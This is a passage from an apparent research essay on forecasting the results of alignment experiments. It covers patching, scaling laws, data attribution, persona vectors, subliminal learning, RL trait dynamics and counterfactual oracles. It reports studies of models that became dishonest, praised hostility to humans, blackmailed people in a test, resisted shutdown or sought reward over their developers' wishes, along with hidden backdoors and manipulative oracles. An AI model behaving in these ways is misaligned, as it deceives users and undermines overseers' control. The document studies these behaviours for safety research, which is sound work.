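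Prediction can replace more experiments when researchers want a component's average effect over thousands of similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured some components on a set of calibration prompts, then used the results to correct estimates of attention heads' average effects on new prompts without further patching. This cut the error of attribution patching by 75% to 79% for factual recall. They estimate that, where calibration helps, it saves more work than it takes after 500 to 2,700 prompts. But it raised the error by 52% on indirect objects in one model, so a team should keep some real measurements out of the calibration to check the corrections.

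Neither method can confirm a circuit, because both estimate the effect of changing one component, and the effect of changing several together may differ from the sum of their individual effects. Attribution patching could also miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a trigger phrase. If the backdoor's attention weight stays close to zero in ordinary text, the gradient there is also close to zero, as in the attention example. Researchers would have to patch in activations from a text containing the trigger, and they may not know what the trigger is.

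Training a learned predictor takes a practical amount of data. Li and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples, and for descriptions of internal features, about 1,000 examples per layer were enough to reach 71% to 89% of the final scores. Checking a predictor's accuracy takes far fewer. If it is right in 80% of a random sample of 250 interventions, its true accuracy is probably within 5 percentage points of that. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its forecasts are badly wrong would take about 300 random tests with no bad misses. A team would need a new sample for each new model or type of experiment.

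A non-agentic predictor would be most useful for predicting what each rival explanation implies a patching test should show. Calculating a test's expected information gain requires these predictions, and attribution patching can't provide them because it uses the real network to estimate what will actually happen. Once a scaffold has used the predictor's answers to pick the most informative patching tests, researchers can run them, since they take only seconds.

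## Can prediction replace training runs?

A good forecast of a training run would save far more compute than a forecast of a patching test, but how accurate it can be depends on what a team wants to know. Before training starts, researchers can predict fairly closely how well a model will predict text, and somewhat less closely how it will score on benchmarks. It is much harder to predict whether the model will lie to customers, which is the kind of question alignment researchers mostly ask.

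### Loss and benchmark scores

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. Researchers fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses of many small models, then use it to extrapolate to larger ones. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and arrived at

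*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became.

Suppose a team has trained a model with 1 billion parameters (*N*) on 20 billion tokens (*D*) and has a hundred times as much computation available for the next one. Computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the team can use the increase to raise *N*, *D* or both.

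| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 |
| Larger model, same data | 100 billion | 20 billion | 2.30 |
| Same model, more data | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2.19 |
| Ten times as much of each | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 |

The team can choose the last option without trying the other two. Extrapolating much further is riskier. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they had recovered from the original paper's plots. Their version also gives 2.13 for the last option, but for a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, it gives 1.88 while the original gives 1.80.

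Benchmark scores usually improve as loss falls, but often not in a straight line. If an answer has ten tokens and all must be right, raising the accuracy on each token from 80% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 60%. A team might miss this jump if it extrapolated the share of correct answers, but would probably predict it by extrapolating the accuracy per token. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Other tests were less predictable. Larger models had been doing worse on one that asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

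Loss is a poor guide to rare behavior. If a backdoor changes the loss by 3 on one token in 100,000, the average moves by 0.00003, too little to notice. The formula also predicts the same loss for two runs of the same size on different data. A team could use forecasts like those Wang and colleagues tested for capabilities, but alignment experiments often compare how datasets affect character.

### Estimating the effect of removing data

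Data attribution estimates how a model would have turned out if its training data had been different. Researchers give each training example a weight, 1 if it is in the dataset and 0 if it isn't. *f*(*w*) is some measurement of the model trained with weights *w*, such as its loss on a test question. Calculating *f* exactly requires retraining the model. A datamodel is a function that approximates *f* without retraining. Researchers built the first datamodels by training very many models on random parts of a dataset and fitting a linear function to the results, which is worthwhile only for someone who needs a great many predictions.

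The influence function needs only one trained model. It treats *f* as a straight line near the full dataset:

*f̂*(*w*) = *f*(1) + Σ (∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ)(*w*ᵢ − 1),

where *f*(1) is the measurement with every example included, and the derivatives are the influences of the individual examples. Suppose the model fine-tuned on sales conversations gives a false answer to a medical question with probability 0.30, and three of the conversations have influences of 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01. Removing all three should lower the probability to 0.25.

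Attribution patching uses the same approximation, but here the derivatives are much harder to calculate because each example affects every later training step. Most earlier methods approximated them, with poor results. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculated them exactly by working backward through the whole training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation takes about as much computation as the training itself and gives predictions for every subset of the data. With the computation of about two training runs instead of a thousand, a team could therefore predict how a thousand different deletions would affect one measurement.

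Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

These correlations come from retraining with the same starting weights and the same order of data. Ordinary retraining changes both, and then

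average of (*f̂* − *f*)² = (*f̂* − average of *f*)² + variance of *f*.

The variance comes from chance, so no method that uses only the data can remove it. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the estimates over several random seeds to find the typical effect of a dataset.

The method also requires smooth training, in which changing the weights of the examples slightly changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, though researchers can often find a similar one that is. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise found that the validity of attribution depends on the training recipe. Removing a random 1% of the examples is also an easier test than removing every conversation that contains an exaggeration, which is a larger and more systematic change that a linear approximation may predict poorly.

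For alignment, the main limitation is that someone must first train the model and decide what to measure, so attribution replaces only the follow-up experiments. For example, it could show which sales conversations made the model lie about medicine, but only after someone had thought to ask the model about medicine.

### Measuring which way a dataset pushes

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators introduced in 2025, can give a forecast before any fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a program can find one from a plain description of the trait. The program collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

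To forecast the effect of a dataset, researchers compare each training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt:

projection difference = average of (*a*_training − *a*_own) · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the persona vector and the two *a*'s are the activations for the two answers. Suppose the sales conversations average 2.1 along the direction for dishonesty, and the model's own answers to the same customers average 0.6. The difference is 1.5. If it is only 0.1 for the neutral conversations, the team should expect the sales data to make the model more dishonest. The comparison with the model's own answers matters because a prompt about fraud might produce a high value whoever answered it.

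In the 2025 experiments, the projection difference predicted which datasets would shift a trait. How far the activations had moved along each vector after fine-tuning also correlated with how strongly the models showed the trait (0.76 to 0.97). The projection difference can also flag individual examples that content filters based on language models miss.

Calculating the difference takes far less work than fine-tuning a model, so a scaffold could do it for every candidate dataset. But somebody has to name the trait first, and the calculation uses the model as it was before training. If training changes how the model represents the trait, or gives the model a trait nobody named, the forecast will miss that change.

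### Two results that surprised researchers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests and answers, where the answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. The resulting model behaved badly far outside coding, which they called emergent misalignment. On a chosen set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, including some that praised Nazis or said AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results with the real ones mixed in. The researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans.

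In a control experiment, the requests said the insecure code was for a class on security, and fine-tuning on the same code did not have this effect. A forecaster that looked only at the code would have given both datasets the same forecast. This suggests that an accurate forecaster would have needed to consider what kind of assistant would write such code in each situation.

According to one theory, persona selection, training makes a model more like whichever characters would have produced the data. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of playing a malicious assistant, who would insert a flaw in half of its answers, while a well-meaning one would do so by accident in 5%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 10, so after three the probability is 91%. In the classroom version, both characters would supply the flaw equally often, so the odds don't change.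 This calculation gets the direction of the effect right but overestimates its size, since the real model misbehaved in only a fifth of its answers after thousands of examples.

In the second case, the result was even harder to predict from the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers, and that copy named owls as its favorite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. They called this subliminal learning. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights.

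Some simple mathematics shows why the starting weights matter. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let *J* describe how the output on some input changes with the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one step toward matching it, using squared error and a learning rate η, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own difference is

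Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference in their outputs is no longer *J*Δ, so the guarantee fails.

To foresee this, a predictor would have needed to know which model wrote the numbers. LawZero's contextualization could help because it records the source of every communication, but the record would have to include the model's version and instructions. Szablewski and colleagues also controlled for the source of their data by using different base models for their teachers and students, to keep subliminal learning out of their results.

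The problem also occurs in practice. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had acquired from supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. A forecast based on visible content would have led researchers to delete them.

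Knowing the teacher isn't always enough, either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined teachers that preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. The vermilion teacher's student had larger gains for red and scarlet than for vermilion. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traits can also pass through a judge's scores, in which case the predictor would need to know about the judge too.

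A different kind of calculation might reveal what reading can't. A method called logit-linear selection goes through ordinary training examples and asks how much likelier each answer becomes when the model has instructions to hold a certain trait:

score = log *P*(answer | instructions, prompt) − log *P*(answer | prompt).

Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples can instill the trait, even if none of them mentions it. A safety team could run the same calculation on a dataset it was about to use, but only for traits it had thought of. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues that researchers may be describing language models in the wrong terms, and that better terms would match what training acts on. If that is right, a predictor could be well calibrated on every hypothesis researchers gave it, and they could still be surprised by what training does next.

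### Forecasting side effects in 2026

The sales-data example now has a real counterpart. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and discovered only after releasing the model that the dataset had made it more dishonest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to collect many more examples.

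One system searches for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects. In one version, a language model writes a description of a dataset, another generates about 150 prompts and answers from it, and the system fine-tunes a small model on them to see whether the target behavior appears. It then keeps and varies the descriptions that work best while looking natural and fooling automated readers. The search and three related methods produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, while earlier work had produced only dozens.

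On 64 of these datasets, machine learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model reached 86%, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a different test in *Alignment Forecasting* and got a much less favorable result. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as sycophancy. Forecasters estimated the probability that a given dataset would clearly increase a given misbehavior in a given model. The final test used only the five strongest models, and only datasets that the forecasters had not seen.

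The main score was AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the misbehavior increased than to a random case where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Frontier models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and a model asked about its own future training did worse than guessing. A language model fine-tuned on the task scored 0.68.

Chen and colleagues did better, scoring 0.80, by splitting the task. Their system has a language model search the dataset and report anything corrupting in it. It then rates how coherently the data push toward each misbehavior. A simple regression combines these ratings with how often that misbehavior had increased in earlier experiments and how often the target model already shows it.

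Frontier models did well in one study and badly in the other, probably because the questions differ. Ye and colleagues asked which effect a dataset has, given that it has one. Chen and colleagues asked whether a dataset has an effect at all, and only about 22% of cases did. A team deciding whether to train on a dataset needs the answer to the second question.

The second study also scored the stated probabilities, which the studies of benchmark forecasts mostly did not. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who answered 22% every time would score about 0.172. Chen and colleagues' system scored 0.134, which is roughly a fifth better. The system has real skill, but a team that relied on its predictions alone would often be wrong.

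The result may also reflect skill at a fairly easy version of the task. The regression depended almost entirely on the strongest corrupting influence the language model had found in the data, and many of the datasets contained bad behavior that the researchers had put there. The language model would find little in a dataset of numbers generated by a model that prefers owls. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither frontier models nor human annotators could effectively identify the signals behind unintended behavior in the datasets it considered. Filtering real data with Chen and colleagues' ratings often improved the multiple-choice results, but a separate audit of the models' conversations found little benefit.

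A small training run may be a useful compromise between prediction and a full-scale run. Ye and colleagues searched with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, yet many of their datasets had the same side effect in larger models and in other model families. But when Chen and colleagues gave one forecaster the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data, it was still less accurate than the system that read the data closely.

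### How alignment training generalizes

Good behavior can spread unexpectedly too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its misbehavior on this test, although giving advice is very different from facing temptation. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, or on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

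Training on situations much like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. A forecaster that judged each dataset by its resemblance to the test would have predicted the higher score correctly but wrongly concluded that the model had become safer. A forecast is only as useful as the measurement it predicts, so a team should ask the predictor about several dissimilar measurements before choosing a training method.

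### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than fine-tuning because the model generates its own training data as it goes, and there is no finished dataset to read. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread although nobody rewards it. If *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability, the average level of the trait changes by

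Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + average of ω Δ*s*.

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The second term is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose 20% of answers are flattering, and an update multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2, or 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24%.

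One test of the equation used a model with half a billion parameters that learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, and the equation closely matched this behavior.

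It doesn't forecast the change, however, because calculating ω requires the updated model. A team could make a rough forecast by sampling answers before training and checking whether those that follow the suggestion earn more reward. That should give the direction of the first few updates. Later updates are harder to forecast, since following suggestions becomes less useful as the model gets better at arithmetic.

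Rare traits are another difficulty. If one answer in 10,000 shows a trait, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such answers. But if each update multiplied the odds of the trait by 1.1, more than half the answers would show it after 100 updates.

A team can also stop a training run early and extrapolate the rest of the weight changes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found that the most important part of the change in a model's weights follows nearly a straight line during training. Extrapolating from the early part of a run made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. This only shortens the run, and the extrapolated model could have different side effects from a fully trained one even if its reasoning scores are good.

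A more ambitious theory is Trait Selection Decomposition, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues presented in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It is meant to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in every environment. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

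As a toy example, suppose a skill that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking, which works in all of them. Each update in which a strategy works multiplies its weight by 1.1. After 100 updates in the skill's environment, both have grown equally, so the skill is still 100 times as common. If the 100 updates are instead spread evenly over 20 environments, the skill works in only five updates while reward-seeking works in all 100, and reward-seeking ends up about 86 times as common as the skill.

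*Physics of RL* analyzes a fuller toy model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires the variety to grow by roughly the same factor.

Apollo Research reports that experiments on several reinforcement learning pipelines confirmed the decomposition. These results support the decomposition as an account of how traits change, but the prediction about the variety of environments needs its own test. Researchers could train some copies of a model on a few environments and others on many, using the same amount of compute for each copy, and then measure reward-seeking in each.

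The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference could be due to Olmo 3's less varied training, but it could also be due to the size of the model, the length of its training or the details of the test.

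## When must an experiment still be run?

Researchers may not know a result because they haven't computed it or because they lack facts it depends on, and the dispute over reward-seeking involves both. Olmo 3's weights are public, so the result of training it further with a particular program, dataset and random seed is already determined, and enough computation would reveal it. A predictor could in principle replace that kind of experiment. Why o3 behaved as it did may depend on details of its training that OpenAI has not published. Reasoning alone can't supply those details, so somebody has to obtain them.

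### Missing facts and missing computation

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues call the first kind of ignorance computational uncertainty, because more computation reduces it without new data. In the board game Go, for example, the rules fit on a page of code and determine the best move in any position, but nobody can compute that move exactly. Many alignment experiments are similar.

| Question | What the predictor lacks |
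|---|---|
| Will erasing layer 20 stop this model's false answers? | Computation, if it has the weights and the prompts |
| Will fine-tuning on this dataset make the model deceptive? | Computation, if it has the code, data and random seed |
| Will customers notice that the assistant exaggerates? | Facts about the customers |
| Did another company train its model on our test questions? | Facts about that company's data |

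The conditions in the first two rows are strict. A predictor that receives only a one-line description of an experiment lacks facts it needs, however long it computes. Even sending a language model the same request twice can produce different answers. Willison (2025) quotes research that traces this mainly to the load on the server, which changes how many requests the server processes together. Predicting the exact answer would therefore require knowing the load.

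Uncertainty about a computation also fits awkwardly with the idea of a posterior. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that fully consistent probabilities must assign probability 1 to everything that can be proved, including the output of any program that finishes. By that standard, running a fully specified program has an expected information gain of zero. A real predictor falls short of the standard, so if it gives two possible outputs 50% each, running the program gives the researchers one bit of information.

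*Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has computed whether they are true. For example, if distant digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give about a 10% chance that a particular one is a 7. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the algorithm's probabilities for a series of true statements can become accurate faster than anyone could verify the statements one by one. The paper compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of the earlier ones. A predictor might similarly learn from a thousand finished training runs to predict the result of the next. But these guarantees apply in the long run, so a team can't use them to decide whether to trust the forecast it has today. Bengio and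 colleagues' 2026 paper leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

### Computations with no known shortcut

Some computations have no known method that is much faster than carrying out every step, and training a neural network can be one of them. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows how to build a network that carries out an arbitrary efficient algorithm while gradient descent trains it. A method that could quickly predict every training run could therefore also quickly predict the output of ordinary programs, but computer scientists have proved that the output of some programs can't be computed much faster than by running them. These networks are artificial, though, and typical training may be much easier to predict.

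How much easier prediction is seems to depend on how detailed the question is. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice. The two runs differed only in one starting weight, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, one copy was 41% accurate and the other 31%. By the end of training, both were at about 90%.

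They also trained 100 copies for each of several sources of randomness. The final accuracy had a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a percentage point, but two copies typically disagreed on more than 10% of the images. Someone who knew the usual accuracy could forecast the next copy's accuracy without training it, but might have to train it to find out how it would classify a particular difficult image.

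*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* reports a similar result for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to simple rules. Some automata have predictable large-scale behavior even though their individual cells appear impossible to predict without simulating every step. For alignment, this suggests that a predictor has a better chance of forecasting the share of false answers across a thousand questions than of forecasting whether one copy of a model will disable its monitoring in one scenario, even though safety can depend on that single case.

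### When a run is worth its cost

A team should run an experiment if the expected loss it avoids exceeds the resources it uses. Suppose that choosing the worse of two training datasets would mean a loss of 100, in whatever units the team uses, and that a decisive run to identify the better one would use 5 of the same units. If the predictor is 80% confident that the first dataset is better, choosing it without a run has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the team should run the experiment. At 97% confidence the expected loss is 3, so the team should skip it. At 95% the two options are equally good.

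The rule works only if the AI's confidence is accurate. If forecasts made with 97% confidence are right only 90% of the time, the expected loss from skipping an experiment is 10, and skipping it was a mistake. Over 100 such decisions, the team would expect to lose 300 but would actually lose about 1,000. Running every experiment would have cost 500.

Most runs are not decisive. Suppose a run identifies the better dataset 90% of the time. At 80% confidence in the forecast, following the run's result cuts the chance of a wrong choice from 20% to 10%. That avoids an expected loss of 10, so the run is still worth its cost of 5. At 92% confidence, the expected loss without a run is 8, which is also more than 5, but the run is worthless because the team would follow the forecast even if the result contradicted it. The probability that the forecast is right and the run is wrong is 0.092, while the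 probability of the reverse is 0.072. A run is worth paying for only if at least one possible result would change the decision.

This reasoning comes from Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) applies it to conclusions reached by thinking, as well as to facts gathered from outside. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the matching rule that computation should continue only while the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and compute spent. A scaffold could therefore choose between acting on the current forecast, letting the predictor compute for longer, and running the experiment. Longer computation might be the best choice before a three-day training run, but it would usually take more time and compute than a ten-second patching test. Finding the best sequence of computations is intractable,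 so the scaffold would do better to look only a step or so ahead.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating how far a predicted probability might be off because of limited training, and using a more cautious threshold when the range of possible error is wide. If the 97% could be anywhere from 90% to 99%, a cautious team would calculate with 90% and run the experiment. This leads to some unnecessary experiments, and it helps only if the estimated range is reliable.

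### Picking the highest forecast

Forecasts can be accurate until people start to act on them, partly because people act on the most favorable ones. If three changes to a training method have no effect, and the forecasts of their effects are unbiased with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest forecast will average 0.85. A team that picks the change with the highest forecast will therefore overestimate its effect on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who take such estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed.

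The same selection happens when a team decides which experiments to skip. Suppose each forecast in a batch has a 90% chance of being right, but the predictor states 97% confidence for half of them and 83% for the rest. Its average stated confidence is 90%, which matches its accuracy. If the team runs the experiments with 83% confidence and skips those with 97%, it relies only on the overconfident forecasts. A predictor that looked accurate on average could cause the serious mistake in the dataset example this way.

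Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which usually moves extreme ones toward the typical value. A forecast that matched the posterior exactly would need no adjustment because it would already account for the chance of being too high. Bengio and colleagues make a related argument for averaging over many theories. They write that when a system relies on a single theory, optimization can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

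*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. At each step, a model proposed four new versions, scored them on a set of test items, and kept the best if it beat the current version. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These scores came from real runs, so choosing the best result can also mislead a team that runs its experiments instead of predicting them, if the experiments are small.

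The effect is worse when most proposals are harmful, as they were after the first rewrite. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that does harm of size *e*, measured with an error whose standard deviation is also *e*. The measurement shows an improvement about one time in six. In those cases it overstates the change by an average of 1.53*e*, so the team sees a gain of about half *e* from a change that does harm of *e*.

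Adjusting the scores made the estimates more accurate, but knowing that a forecast is inflated does not by itself identify a better option. In one analysis with 16 items, the unadjusted advantage of the winning versions was 5 points too high on average, and adjustment brought the average within 0.6 points of the truth. None of the stricter rules Hu and Tang tried for accepting a change led to better final results than keeping whatever scored best.

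Adjustment can also fail when the chosen option is unlike the earlier ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the past treatments were random, the model is accurate and calibrated on past data, and the analysts tested it on held-out data. The model is a straight line, so it predicts that the most extreme treatment is best, where there are few data. None of the predicted benefit is real. The only dependable remedy in such a case is to run the chosen option on fresh data. Hu and Tang found that 64 new test items removed the bias on average, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

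### Forecasts that nobody tests

If a team skips every experiment whose forecast is above 95%, it never tests those forecasts. It might run hundreds of experiments with forecasts of 60% or 80%, find the predictor well calibrated on them, and not learn that its 97% forecasts are right only 90% of the time.

The remedy is to run a random share of the skipped experiments. In the dataset example, 100 checks would cost 500. If the 97% forecasts were right 97% of the time, the team should find about three errors, and if they were right only 90% of the time, about ten. A team that raised an alarm at seven or more errors would catch the inaccurate predictor 88% of the time and wrongly flag an accurate one 3% of the time. Discovering the problem would save an average of 5 on every later decision, which would cover the cost of the checks within 100 decisions.

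Researchers must randomly select which forecasts to check. If they check only the forecasts that look odd, they will find the errors they already suspect and miss errors that look plausible. The scaffold should record each forecast before the selection, so that nobody can revise it afterward. Under the fixed-dataset rule, researchers can add the results to the data for a later Predictor.

### Forecasts that change the result

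A forecast can also change what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an app that predicts the fastest route. If enough drivers follow the prediction, the route becomes congested and the prediction is wrong. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the idea dates to work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s, and a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues founded its study in machine learning.

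The result of a patching test doesn't depend on what anyone predicted, but a forecast can change what people go on to build. Suppose a dataset has a 30% chance of making a model deceptive if the team uses it as it is, but 5% if the team filters it first, and the team filters whenever the forecast is at least 20%. Then no forecast the team acts on can be right, because a forecast of 20% or more leads the team to filter, which makes the real chance 5%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 30%.

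In other cases, more than one forecast would be correct. Suppose a laboratory funds a project only if its forecast chance of success is at least 50%, and the project has an 80% chance of success with funding and a 10% chance without. Forecasts of 80% and 10% would then both be correct, and a predictor that could choose either would be deciding whether the project is funded.

In the 2026 design, a released forecast *q* should satisfy

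*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃*(*y* | *x*) = *q*)),

where *Q̃* is the forecast that people see and "do" means that the scaffold sets it to *q*. In words, *q* should still be the Predictor's estimate after allowing for the effects of releasing *q*. If several numbers qualify, the scaffold chooses by written criteria that people audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for instance by taking the answer that commits least about the future.

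If no number qualifies, Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold can release one that comes close. In the dataset example, the closest number is just under 20%, which is 10 points too low and would lead the team to train on the unfiltered data. It would be better to ask separately about training with the filter and training without it. The answers, 5% and 30%, stay correct whatever the team does.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a more general remedy, the counterfactual oracle. They assumed the worst about the system, namely that it seeks reward and could manipulate people through its answers. Their design removes the benefit of doing so:

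1. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody has seen yet.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. The answer stays hidden from people, and an automatic system waits for the true result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read it.

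Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, which is right if nobody sees the forecast, but if people see it, the profit is 7.8. To be right after publication, the forecast would have had to be 10.5. The oracle's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast, not the profits after publication that investors cared about.

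The design still requires some experiments. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. No one may then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A laboratory could build both conditions into its random checks by sealing the forecast, deciding without it, and opening it only after the run. Such a run would test the predictor's accuracy without letting the forecast affect the result.

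In a variant described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in an imagined world that the system uses for planning. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal is closer to this variant, since its predictor would assume that its answer has no effect, for example because someone deletes it at once. This avoids real erasures, but it also removes the direct evidence that the answers are accurate. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect results and including the outcomes in the training data, but lessons from these situations may not carry over to a laboratory's real decisions. The imagined world will also become less familiar as people rely more on the predictor, because there will be fewer records of decisions they made without it.

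### How many random checks are enough?

If a predictor's error rate is ε, the chance that *n* independent random checks find no errors is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of ε with 95% confidence, a team needs this chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/ε checks. For a rate of 1%, that is the 300 checks mentioned earlier, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, with no errors | Cost at 5 per check |
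|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 295 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 149,780 |

One error in 300 checks raises the limit on the error rate from 1% to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. A team should plan for some errors, because even good predictors make them. In the dataset example, skipping the experiment is worthwhile if the error rate is below 5%, and 59 checks without an error would establish that. But a predictor whose 97% forecasts are right 97% of the time would pass that test only one time in six. With 600 checks, the team could allow 20 errors, and the same predictor would pass nearly three times in four.

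The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If the team asks 30 questions about each of 10 models, it learns less than it would from 300 checks on different models, because an error about one model tends to recur in other questions about that model. If the correlation between errors on the same model were 0.2, a standard correction would reduce the 300 checks to the equivalent of about 44 independent ones, and the limit would be about 7% rather than 1%.

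The team also has to test a sample of the forecasts it acts on. The error rate could be low across all forecasts but high among those that led the team to skip an experiment.

### New kinds of model

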